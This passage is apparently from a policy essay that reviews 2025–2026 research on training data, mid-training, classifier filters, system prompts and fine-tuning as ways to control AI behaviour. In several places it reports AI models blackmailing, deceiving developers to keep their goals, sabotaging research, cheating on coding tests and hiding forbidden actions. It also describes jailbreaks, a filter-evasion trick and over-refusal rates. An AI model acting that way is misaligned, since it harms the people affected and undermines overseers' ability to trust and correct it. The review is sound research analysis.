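Filtering is less promising for behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Instructions for a weapon depend on precise facts from a small number of documents, but any model that can write can be rude. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into harmful replies after safety fine-tuning. A model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. If so, Ohm is right to leave rudeness to fine-tuning, or at least not to rely on deleting rude pages.

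The alternative is to add good examples to the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), looking at how models behave in the role of an AI assistant. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model might learn from them that this is how an AI acts. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic thinks such text was the main reason its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test.

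Tice and colleagues pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added documents that made up about 1% of the training text. These included news reports, research papers and film plots in which an AI faced a difficult choice and acted well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The added documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in the questions drawn from a textbook.

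| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contained | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions from articles, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour. The extra documents lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

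This is good evidence that the effects of early training can outlast fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning was a weak test. Its safety examples dealt mostly with users who ask for harmful things, and few covered deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. The experiment did not test whether the difference would survive fine-tuning aimed at the same behaviour. Also, after fine-tuning, the model trained with extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary web text, which does not fit the theory well.

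In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when in pretraining a model is exposed to a set of values. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents, each responding to the text in light of a written set of values. They compared two models with 3 billion weights and the same fine-tuning, one trained on the comments throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model that saw them early chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. In a smaller pair of models, the difference was about 4 points. The early model kept its advantage after further training on chemistry texts, although that training made every model easier to talk into harmful replies.

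The model trained on the comments late was at least as good as the early one at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Early training improved results on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers were written in the same voice as the comments, so the benefit still depended on suitable fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. When their documents were added in the final 1% of training, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

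Both groups used small models and multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test closer to commercial practice. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on Tice and colleagues' stories of good behaviour, and another copy on their stories of bad behaviour. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. They still differed on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but they showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations, and their average scores were about the same on tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI added the stories after pretraining, so adding them earlier might have worked better.

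### Mid-training on synthetic documents

OpenAI used mid-training, in this case on synthetic documents about how an AI behaves. These documents look like pretraining text, but the developer can practically repeat the training if the result is bad.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents that gave different reasons for preferring certain cheeses. The first copy's documents explained the preference by the cheeses being affordable, and the second's by their being American. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations in which an assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which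 one each copy learned.

The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can take a harmful action to prevent this. Mid-training followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

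However, a few contrary examples can cancel the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who relied on mid-training would therefore have to make sure that almost none of the later examples contradicted the values it taught. A tester who only asked the model about its values would not notice the failure.

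Mid-training does not clearly belong to either side of the argument. It is fine-tuning under Ohm's broad definition, but people who want to shape the training data can call it the last stage of pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes its mid-training, done with a LoRA adapter on one of Meta's open-weight models, as mechanically equivalent to "Synthetic Document Finetuning". Any firm that can fine-tune such a model can do the same. A regulator who wanted developers to teach a model certain values through documents would not have to interfere with pretraining.

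When the goal is to remove knowledge, however, extra documents cannot easily replace a filter. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false information about hazardous biology into the last stage of training, hoping to teach the model wrong answers. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about hazardous biology.

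## The argument for controls around the model

A developer who fine-tunes a model or changes its training data alters billions of weights and cannot tell by inspecting them what else has changed about the model's behaviour. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and control the model's inputs and outputs. A company can rewrite a system prompt or restore the old one in minutes, and anyone who has the text can read the rule. A filter that only blocks answers leaves the others unchanged, so adding one cannot make the model worse at mathematics.

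### Exact rules

The case for controls around the model is strongest when the rule is exact. When a chatbot keeps accusing a surgeon of malpractice, the company can fine-tune the model further, but a few hundred good answers afterwards would not prove that it will never repeat the claim. If the company instead installs software that blocks any answer containing her name, an expert can check the rule by reading a few lines of code.

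OpenAI has done something like this. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that ChatGPT later ended any conversation that mentioned Hood's name, and did the same for at least four other people. It also stopped at the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The company lifted that block about a week after users began asking about it.

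The rule was exact, but it suppressed true statements along with false ones. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a stranger could exploit the block by hiding the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, which made ChatGPT stop without an obvious reason. The filter also did not cover the version of the service that OpenAI sells to software developers, where the names caused no trouble.

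A dispute with Meta shows why that gap matters. The activist Robby Starbuck sued the company in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely said he was at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. According to the complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Meta removed his name from written answers, but a voice feature kept making false claims about him, including that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) quotes a Meta executive's apology that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". The two sides later settled (Fox Business, *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*). If the allegation is right, the model could still produce the false story, and the filter blocked it only in written answers.

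### How a classifier filter works

A list of forbidden words works poorly for a subject like chemical weapons, because a school textbook and a weapons manual share most of their vocabulary. For such subjects, companies use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains one. Staff first write a "constitution" that describes allowed and forbidden content. It might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of each kind, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. The company trains the classifier on these samples and on a set of harmless questions, so that it learns what to let through.

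In the 2025 system, one classifier scored the user's request before the main model received it, and a second scored the answer as the model generated it and could stop it partway. Each classifier examined only its own side of the conversation, which was a weakness because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a system that examines both sides together:

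1. A very cheap test, called a linear probe, screens every exchange. It reuses numbers that the main model produces internally while it reads and writes.
2. If the probe's score is high, the software passes the exchange to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the answer alongside the request.
3. If the combined score is also high, the software blocks the answer.

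The probe is simple enough to write down. If $\phi_t$ is the list of internal numbers at token *t*, the probability that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \phi_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ again turns a number into a probability. In training, the researchers averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word could not mark a whole exchange as harmful. The first stage can afford to be over-cautious, because a false alarm there costs only a second check. In an earlier version without probes, it passed on about 10% of all traffic.

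The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic and required about 1% more computing. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe the 0.05% as the share of exchanges the system flagged in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which software runs on real traffic without acting on it. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions.

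Even a rate this low produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose ten in every million exchanges are genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches all ten. It would also flag about 500 harmless exchanges, which would make up 98% of everything it flagged. A company could reasonably refuse to answer a flagged request, but it should not report the user to the police on that evidence.

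These false alarms also affect some users more than others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it set the filter to catch almost every question about biology and pass it to a less capable model. Most users would hardly have noticed, but a biologist would have found the new model close to useless for work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, made new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. These changes cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, though professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

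That took several weeks, so although a system prompt or a list of names can be changed in minutes, a good classifier takes longer. Still, Anthropic argues that starting with a crude filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier. It later narrowed the filter without changing the main model.

The method is also only a partial alternative to fine-tuning. Cunningham and colleagues made their larger classifiers by fine-tuning Claude Haiku models, Anthropic's small language models, to tell good requests from bad ones. Keeping these classifiers separate from the model that talks to the user does limit the effect of mistakes, since a badly trained classifier will block the wrong things but cannot change how the main model writes.

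### What a few lines did to Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's system prompt, sometimes after Musk had complained that its answers were too progressive. The New York Times measured the effect, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters used xAI's developer service to give the model the system prompts the company had used on different dates, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

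One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, in which xAI asked for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly on government and the economy. Without xAI's prompts, the answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

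If the underlying model stayed the same throughout, as the method implies, the prompt alone caused these shifts. But Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so a few sentences of instruction did not override everything the model had learned in training.

The same power makes the method fragile. Late on 7 July, an update to xAI's code restored some discarded instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints the explanation from xAI, which experimented with the instructions to find the cause and blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction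 to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, but a chatbot that matches the tone of each post will produce extremist replies on a network where some posts are extremist.

Grok's output could also change without a decision by the company. In May, an employee acting alone had added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the theme in public. According to The Decoder, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" and restored the previous version. In both cases, the company reversed the change quickly, which is an advantage of using prompts. But a prompt change that takes minutes can also reach every user before anyone has tested it.

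Afterwards xAI began to publish its prompts, which made later changes easy to follow. When Grok was found to be looking up Musk's views before giving its own, the company added an instruction to base its responses on independent analysis, and the programmer Simon Willison could point to the exact line. Outsiders could not inspect a round of fine-tuning so easily. This advantage lasts only while the company keeps publishing, so outsiders also need ways to detect a slant by testing. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried one auditing method on the real Grok 4 prompt and on a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on prompts of that length and complexity.

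### Where these controls run out

Downloaded weights do not include the developer's prompts and filters. Ohm notes that a company that keeps its weights private might be able to entangle the model and its filters so thoroughly that a thief would struggle to separate them. This would not help a company that publishes its weights.

System prompts are also limited because models follow long lists of instructions imperfectly. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and asked for a short essay. Software could easily check the rules, which included a required first word, a ban on exclamation marks, and words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that obeyed them all, however the list was laid out.

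A model that independently followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. Most companies would accept an answer that broke one minor rule, but breaking a rule that a court had ordered would be a real problem. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that seven models followed rules less reliably when the rules came later in the list, and also as the answer went on. A company that added a line to its prompt after every complaint could therefore not count on the model to follow the later ones.

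Filters avoid this weakness because they do not depend on the main model's obedience, but they cannot give the model judgement. Suppose a user writes that they have just swallowed a whole packet of ibuprofen. The right reply is to tell them to get emergency help at once. A filter that blocks any answer containing a dose might block that reply if it repeated the amount, and a filter that let the reply through would not have improved it. A classifier can judge, to some extent, whether an answer is acceptable, but the main model still has to produce an acceptable answer, and the quality of that answer depends on training. A system prompt can include instructions to be tactful or cautious, but only a model that has learned how to be tactful or cautious can follow them.

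### Using several layers

Many developers therefore combine the methods. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse dangerous requests and puts classifiers around the models, but still recommends "complementary defenses" because some jailbreaks may get past the classifiers. Ohm emphasises fine-tuning but expects legal intervention at all four stages. A developer who combines methods might remove weapons research from the training data, teach tone and judgement through fine-tuning, describe a service's purpose in its system prompt, and keep filters for exact rules and rare but serious dangers.

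If fine-tuning fails to stop one dangerous request in 20 and a filter also misses one in 20, the two together miss only one in 400, provided that their failures are unrelated. The failures will often be related, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and their separate classifiers picked up partly different signs of harm, so the combination could be more robust than either alone.

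Each layer also adds its own mistakes. A harmless request has to get past every layer, so a filter's false alarms add to any over-refusal the developer has trained into the model. Layering is hard to reconcile with Chau's single point of control. If a dangerous answer reaches a user, the firm that pretrained the model, the firm that fine-tuned it and the firm that runs the service can each argue that another firm's layer should have stopped it.

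## How far fine-tuning changes tone, values and political slant

Ohm and Chau both rely on a 2021 OpenAI experiment in which fine-tuning on 80 questions and answers changed the values that GPT-3 expressed. The effect was smaller and less even than the policy arguments suggest. Studies of current models have confirmed that a little fine-tuning can change a lot of behaviour. Researchers still disagree about whether the change extends to situations unlike those in the training data.

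### Eighty questions and answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, politics, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a short position on each for the model to follow. On beauty, for example, the model was to treat attractiveness as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards.

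They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as science, history and government policy, and the other ten were on subjects the model had handled badly. No answer was longer than 340 words, so the answers totalled at most about 27,000 words.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights and tested them on 40 new questions. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model produced it. The table gives the average ratings for four of the eight subjects.

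| Subject | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

A rating of 3.58 for politics is a clear improvement, but many answers still match the position only partly. One test question asked how to "correct electoral votes so the right person wins". The base model advised acting before the result reached Congress. The fine-tuned model replied that no such procedure exists, which is much better, but it did not object to the interference, although the position required it to.

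Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised its answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect it was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed similar values. For the same reason, they think almost any position could be taught this way, though values that are rare in the pretraining text might be harder. If they are right about the role of pretraining, PALMS is evidence only that fine-tuning can bring out values already in that text. The largest models improved the most, and the researchers suggest that still larger ones would need fewer examples.

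The experiment is less conclusive about values than about behaviour in general because of its control group. Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies of GPT-3 on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia, and these copies improved much less. But the passages were not questions and answers, and GPT-3 was a rambling base model, so any set of calm, well-organised answers might have raised its ratings. The researchers suggest training a copy on the opposite values as a better control.

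The figure of 80 also leaves out some of the work. One of the researchers wrote the first set of answers, but the model trained on them gave poor and often more biased replies, so the team hired a writer. After the first round of tests, they added questions to fix the remaining weaknesses. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflicts in GPT-3, says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, and argues that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all affect the result.

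### Political slant

Chau describes PALMS as an attempt to give a model left-wing biases, and concludes from its success that political bias has a straightforward technical solution. But the PALMS position on politics was "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law", along with opposition to interference in democratic processes. Some of its other positions lean towards progressive language, such as a warning against "imperialist ideals" of normality, and Solaiman and Dennison admit that they wrote from one American cultural viewpoint. However, the raters scored how closely an answer matched the written positions, and nobody measured whether the model had moved left or right.

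David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, tested this more directly. He used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT models that leaned right or left, then gave them political-orientation questionnaires. Their answers moved in the intended direction. According to Rozado, the computing for one of these projects cost less than $300, including failed attempts and testing. Moving models in both directions also comes closer to the experimental control that PALMS lacked, since good writing alone would not make one copy conservative and another progressive.

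This is good evidence that a developer can give a model a slant, but weaker evidence that a developer can easily remove one. A developer who wants a conservative model can use training examples that all push the same way. To make a model neutral, the developer has to decide what counts as neutral on abortion, taxes and immigration, and then get the model to treat both sides equally well on each issue. A model could get a centrist overall score while being too progressive on one issue and too conservative on another.

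Questionnaires also record only the opinions a model states. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues asked models whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, and the models usually disagreed. When told to write a reason why it is one, the same models often did. Even a model with no safety examples in its fine-tuning stated acceptable opinions. A chatbot could therefore test as neutral and still write a much better speech for one party than for the other, so anyone checking for political slant should ask for both speeches.

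### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi and colleagues mainly tested how many examples it takes to make a model refuse harmful requests. They trained LoRA adapters for three open-weight models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with an answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

Without these examples, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious requests that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, about 2% to 5% of the training data, made the model's answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on general tests.

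With 2,000 examples, the model became over-cautious. It treated more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds, as dangerous, apparently because they shared words with harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data needed more harmless questions like these for the model to learn to tell "kill weeds" from "kill people". Over-refusal may therefore come as much from a poor choice of examples as from a large number of them.

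The wording of the examples mattered too. A model trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", was more likely to obey an instruction to write a guide to breaking into a house than a model trained to refuse harmful instructions. A person who understood why the question was harmful would refuse the instruction too, so the model had learned something narrower than the value its trainers had in mind. The researchers tested only direct requests, so a user trying to trick the model would probably have found more gaps.

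### How much supervised fine-tuning does in Gemini

GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models are now very old, and today's models go through much longer and more varied training. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a comparison that shows which training stages matter for safety. Its researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only the supervised fine-tuning from Google's usual training process. They then compared the results with the public versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

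The two groups behaved very similarly. The researchers measured how often the models made the wrong choice in moral dilemmas, suspected they were being tested, refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones. They also gave the models a programming problem that could be solved by cheating, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The team had not expected the result and now plans to focus more of its safety work on supervised fine-tuning.

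This supports Ohm's choice of stage, at least for Gemini, but it does not support the claim that a small dataset is enough. The models were fine-tuned on Google's full set of examples, and the post does not give its size. The researchers also did not compare the models with their base versions, so much of the good behaviour could come from pretraining. They attribute it to pretraining and fine-tuning together, and warn that other companies' models, or later versions of Gemini, may be different.

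### Rewarding good character

Google's reinforcement learning had little effect on model values, but reinforcement learning with other scoring criteria can have a large effect, as OpenAI found in the same month.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They had a language model write realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure, in subjects including health, law and engineering. They then replaced 5% of OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data with these conversations. Their baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard data.

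For example, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asked only for calming film recommendations. The baseline model simply gave them, while the trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before recommending any films.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 out of 1. The trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and performance got significantly worse on three.

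Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model in which the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. It still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of them, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Memorised medical advice cannot easily explain that improvement. However, the health-only model's gain on a general test of misalignment was under four points and could have been due to chance.

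In another control, the researchers kept the full set of trait conversations but scored the answers for general helpfulness. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, whereas seven had with the original scoring. A developer could therefore buy or copy a good set of questions and see no significant improvement without the right standard for judging the answers.

Some of the improvement came from extra caution. Full or partial refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers on the safety evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

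The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When the researchers instructed both models to give misleading medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when instructed to give careful guidance, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

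OpenAI also tried to degrade the model's behaviour by later fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Its score on a physician-written health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's, which fell by 0.35. On a general test of misalignment, its score fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model in this experiment had not been through any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, so the result is weak evidence that the trait data made the difference.

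### Teaching the reasons

In PALMS and the LLaMA study, models learned from examples. Anthropic has compared this approach with teaching a model why one action is better than another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three fictional tests in which a model works as an agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, did one of these things in 22% of trials.

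The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained on only the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. When they trained on new transcripts in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate of bad behaviour dropped sharply.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
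| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row matters most for the argument about small datasets. In those conversations, the user faces an ethical problem, such as a chance to get around some form of oversight, and the model only gives advice. Training on them still matched the best result from training on test-like cases, using about a twenty-eighth as much data. It also gave the best overall score on a separate set of automated audits.

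Training on situations like the tests did not carry over to different situations in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations that looked different, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Repeating only the blackmail scenario would have missed this misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also suggest why Claude 4 models had these problems. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations, while the tests required a model to use software tools. When the researchers later added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, without giving the model any reason to use them, misbehaviour fell substantially. Bianchi and colleagues had found a similar effect with questions and instructions three years earlier, and a change in the format of the task could still weaken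 the training of a far more capable model.

The comparison between reasons and examples does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the answers with reasons were also better answers. When the researchers skipped the final step in making the advice dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. That step could have improved the reasoning, the tone and the advice itself. The experiment shows that careful answers worked better, and gives some support to the idea that the reasons were responsible.

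### How a written value becomes training data

All these methods begin with a document. PALMS had a page or two of positions, OpenAI had descriptions of fifteen traits, and Anthropic has a long "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave and why. Someone has to turn the document into examples or scores before it can change a model's weights, and this requires many decisions.

In PALMS, people did nearly all the work of turning a position into a question, then an outline of a good answer, then the finished answer. The position on health was that the model should not diagnose illnesses or recommend treatment. A model following this position would tell the user who asks about ibuprofen and high blood pressure to see a professional.

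Language models now do most of the writing. Anthropic's advice dataset went through these steps:

1. The researchers divided the constitution into short sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem related to a section.
3. Claude wrote the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered it, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
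6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer.

The researchers removed the temporary instructions before training, so that the model would learn to behave this way without them.

Reinforcement learning requires turning a written value into a marking scheme. In OpenAI's study, a language model received one trait and one subject and generated a conversation and a list of what a good answer should include and avoid. In one conversation, which tested truthfulness in health, the user could not find a study the assistant had cited earlier on turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease. A good answer had to withdraw the claim clearly, invent no new references and separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on a related illness. A similar scheme for the ibuprofen question might give marks for mentioning blood pressure and deduct them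 for only referring the user to a pharmacist, an answer PALMS would have rewarded.

The documents also leave room for conflict. Anthropic reserves the right to add guidelines on specific matters, including medical advice. Claude should give these guidelines priority over general helpfulness, but they must never contradict the constitution as a whole. A person or a model still has to decide how this applies to a particular question, such as one about painkillers.

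Mistakes in the interpretation go directly into the training data. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic was then using to score answers in reinforcement learning. The results were even worse than the 15% in the table, and the researchers concluded that this model was poor at representing how an agent should behave in such situations. A legislature could write an excellent list of values and see little benefit if the model that scores the answers applies it incorrectly. An inspector would need to see the examples and marking schemes as well as the published document.

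Developers can also train models directly on documents, as in the mid-training experiments by Li and colleagues. Anthropic trained a model on texts about its constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which reduced the model's blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's content better from the documents than from question-and-answer versions of the same material. However, learning the content does not guarantee that a model will act on it, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high.

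### Whether the findings conflict

The results from OpenAI and Anthropic seem hard to reconcile with a later judgement from inside Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, has recently spent much of its time investigating real incidents, including ones in which Claude attacked real people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

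Much of the apparent conflict arises because the groups define success differently. OpenAI asked whether a model improved on average, compared with a model that lacked the extra training. By that standard, a rise from 0.136 to 0.400 on the programming test is a big success, but the model still cheats a great deal, which matters to someone who has to rely on it. The training also produced no clear improvement on 23 of OpenAI's 53 evaluations, and results got worse on three of those. An investigator who started from a failure in one of those areas could fairly call the effect narrow.

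The studies also evaluated different training methods. Kutasov and colleagues report both good and bad generalisation, and their bad results came from the approach most developers would try first. Lindsey's "often" refers to the company's attempts in general, including those that would not be chosen for a paper. Both accounts could be true if most alignment training generalises poorly and a few carefully designed datasets do much better.

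Researchers also use "generalise" for very different degrees of transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design fine-tuning methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on one processor. The best methods reduced their target problem, and the improvement carried over to a different test of the same problem and to models more than four times as large. This is very encouraging for developers who know what is wrong, but we can infer less from it about problems that nobody has described yet.

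New problems keep appearing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed up the original blackmail tests and reported four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Developers had known about the blackmail for a year by then, but fixing it had evidently not made models behave well in every similar role.

Researchers still disagree about what fine-tuning changes. If a model has something like a general character, training it to be honest about medicine should also make it more honest about computer code, and OpenAI's health-only experiment is the best evidence for this. If a model instead has a large collection of separate habits, each habit needs its own training examples. OpenAI compared 13 of its models on 33 alignment evaluations to see whether models that did well on one also did well on the others.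 The average correlation was about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this is more than chance would produce. But it is low enough that a good result on one evaluation does little to predict the results on most of the others.

The evidence so far fits a modest version of the policy argument. A small amount of good fine-tuning data can reliably move a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, but not reliably to a chosen level. The effect sometimes extends to subjects that weren't in the data. This is enough control for most of Ohm's goals, but Chau's plan needs more than anyone has demonstrated. The evidence on political slant is also older and more limited, since none of these 2026 experiments was designed to change a model's politics.

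### A better test

A more decisive experiment would combine controls that the existing studies used separately. Researchers could train three copies of the same base model, one to treat political parties fairly, one to favour a particular party, and one on answers to the same questions that leave politics out. The datasets would match in size, format and quality of writing, which would remove the main doubt about PALMS. Repeating the experiment with 80, 800 and 8,000 examples would show how much data the effect requires.

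The researchers would then test all three copies on tasks increasingly unlike the training data. They might start with reworded questions, then ask for campaign speeches, then summaries of news reports, and finally give each copy a long job as an agent, such as choosing guests for a series of public debates. The difference between the copies at each step would show how far the effect of the training extended. If the fair copy scored 90 out of 100 on familiar questions and the partisan copy scored 30, the gap would be 60 points. If they scored 70 and 55 on the agent's job, the gap would be 15 points, so a quarter of the effect would have carried over.

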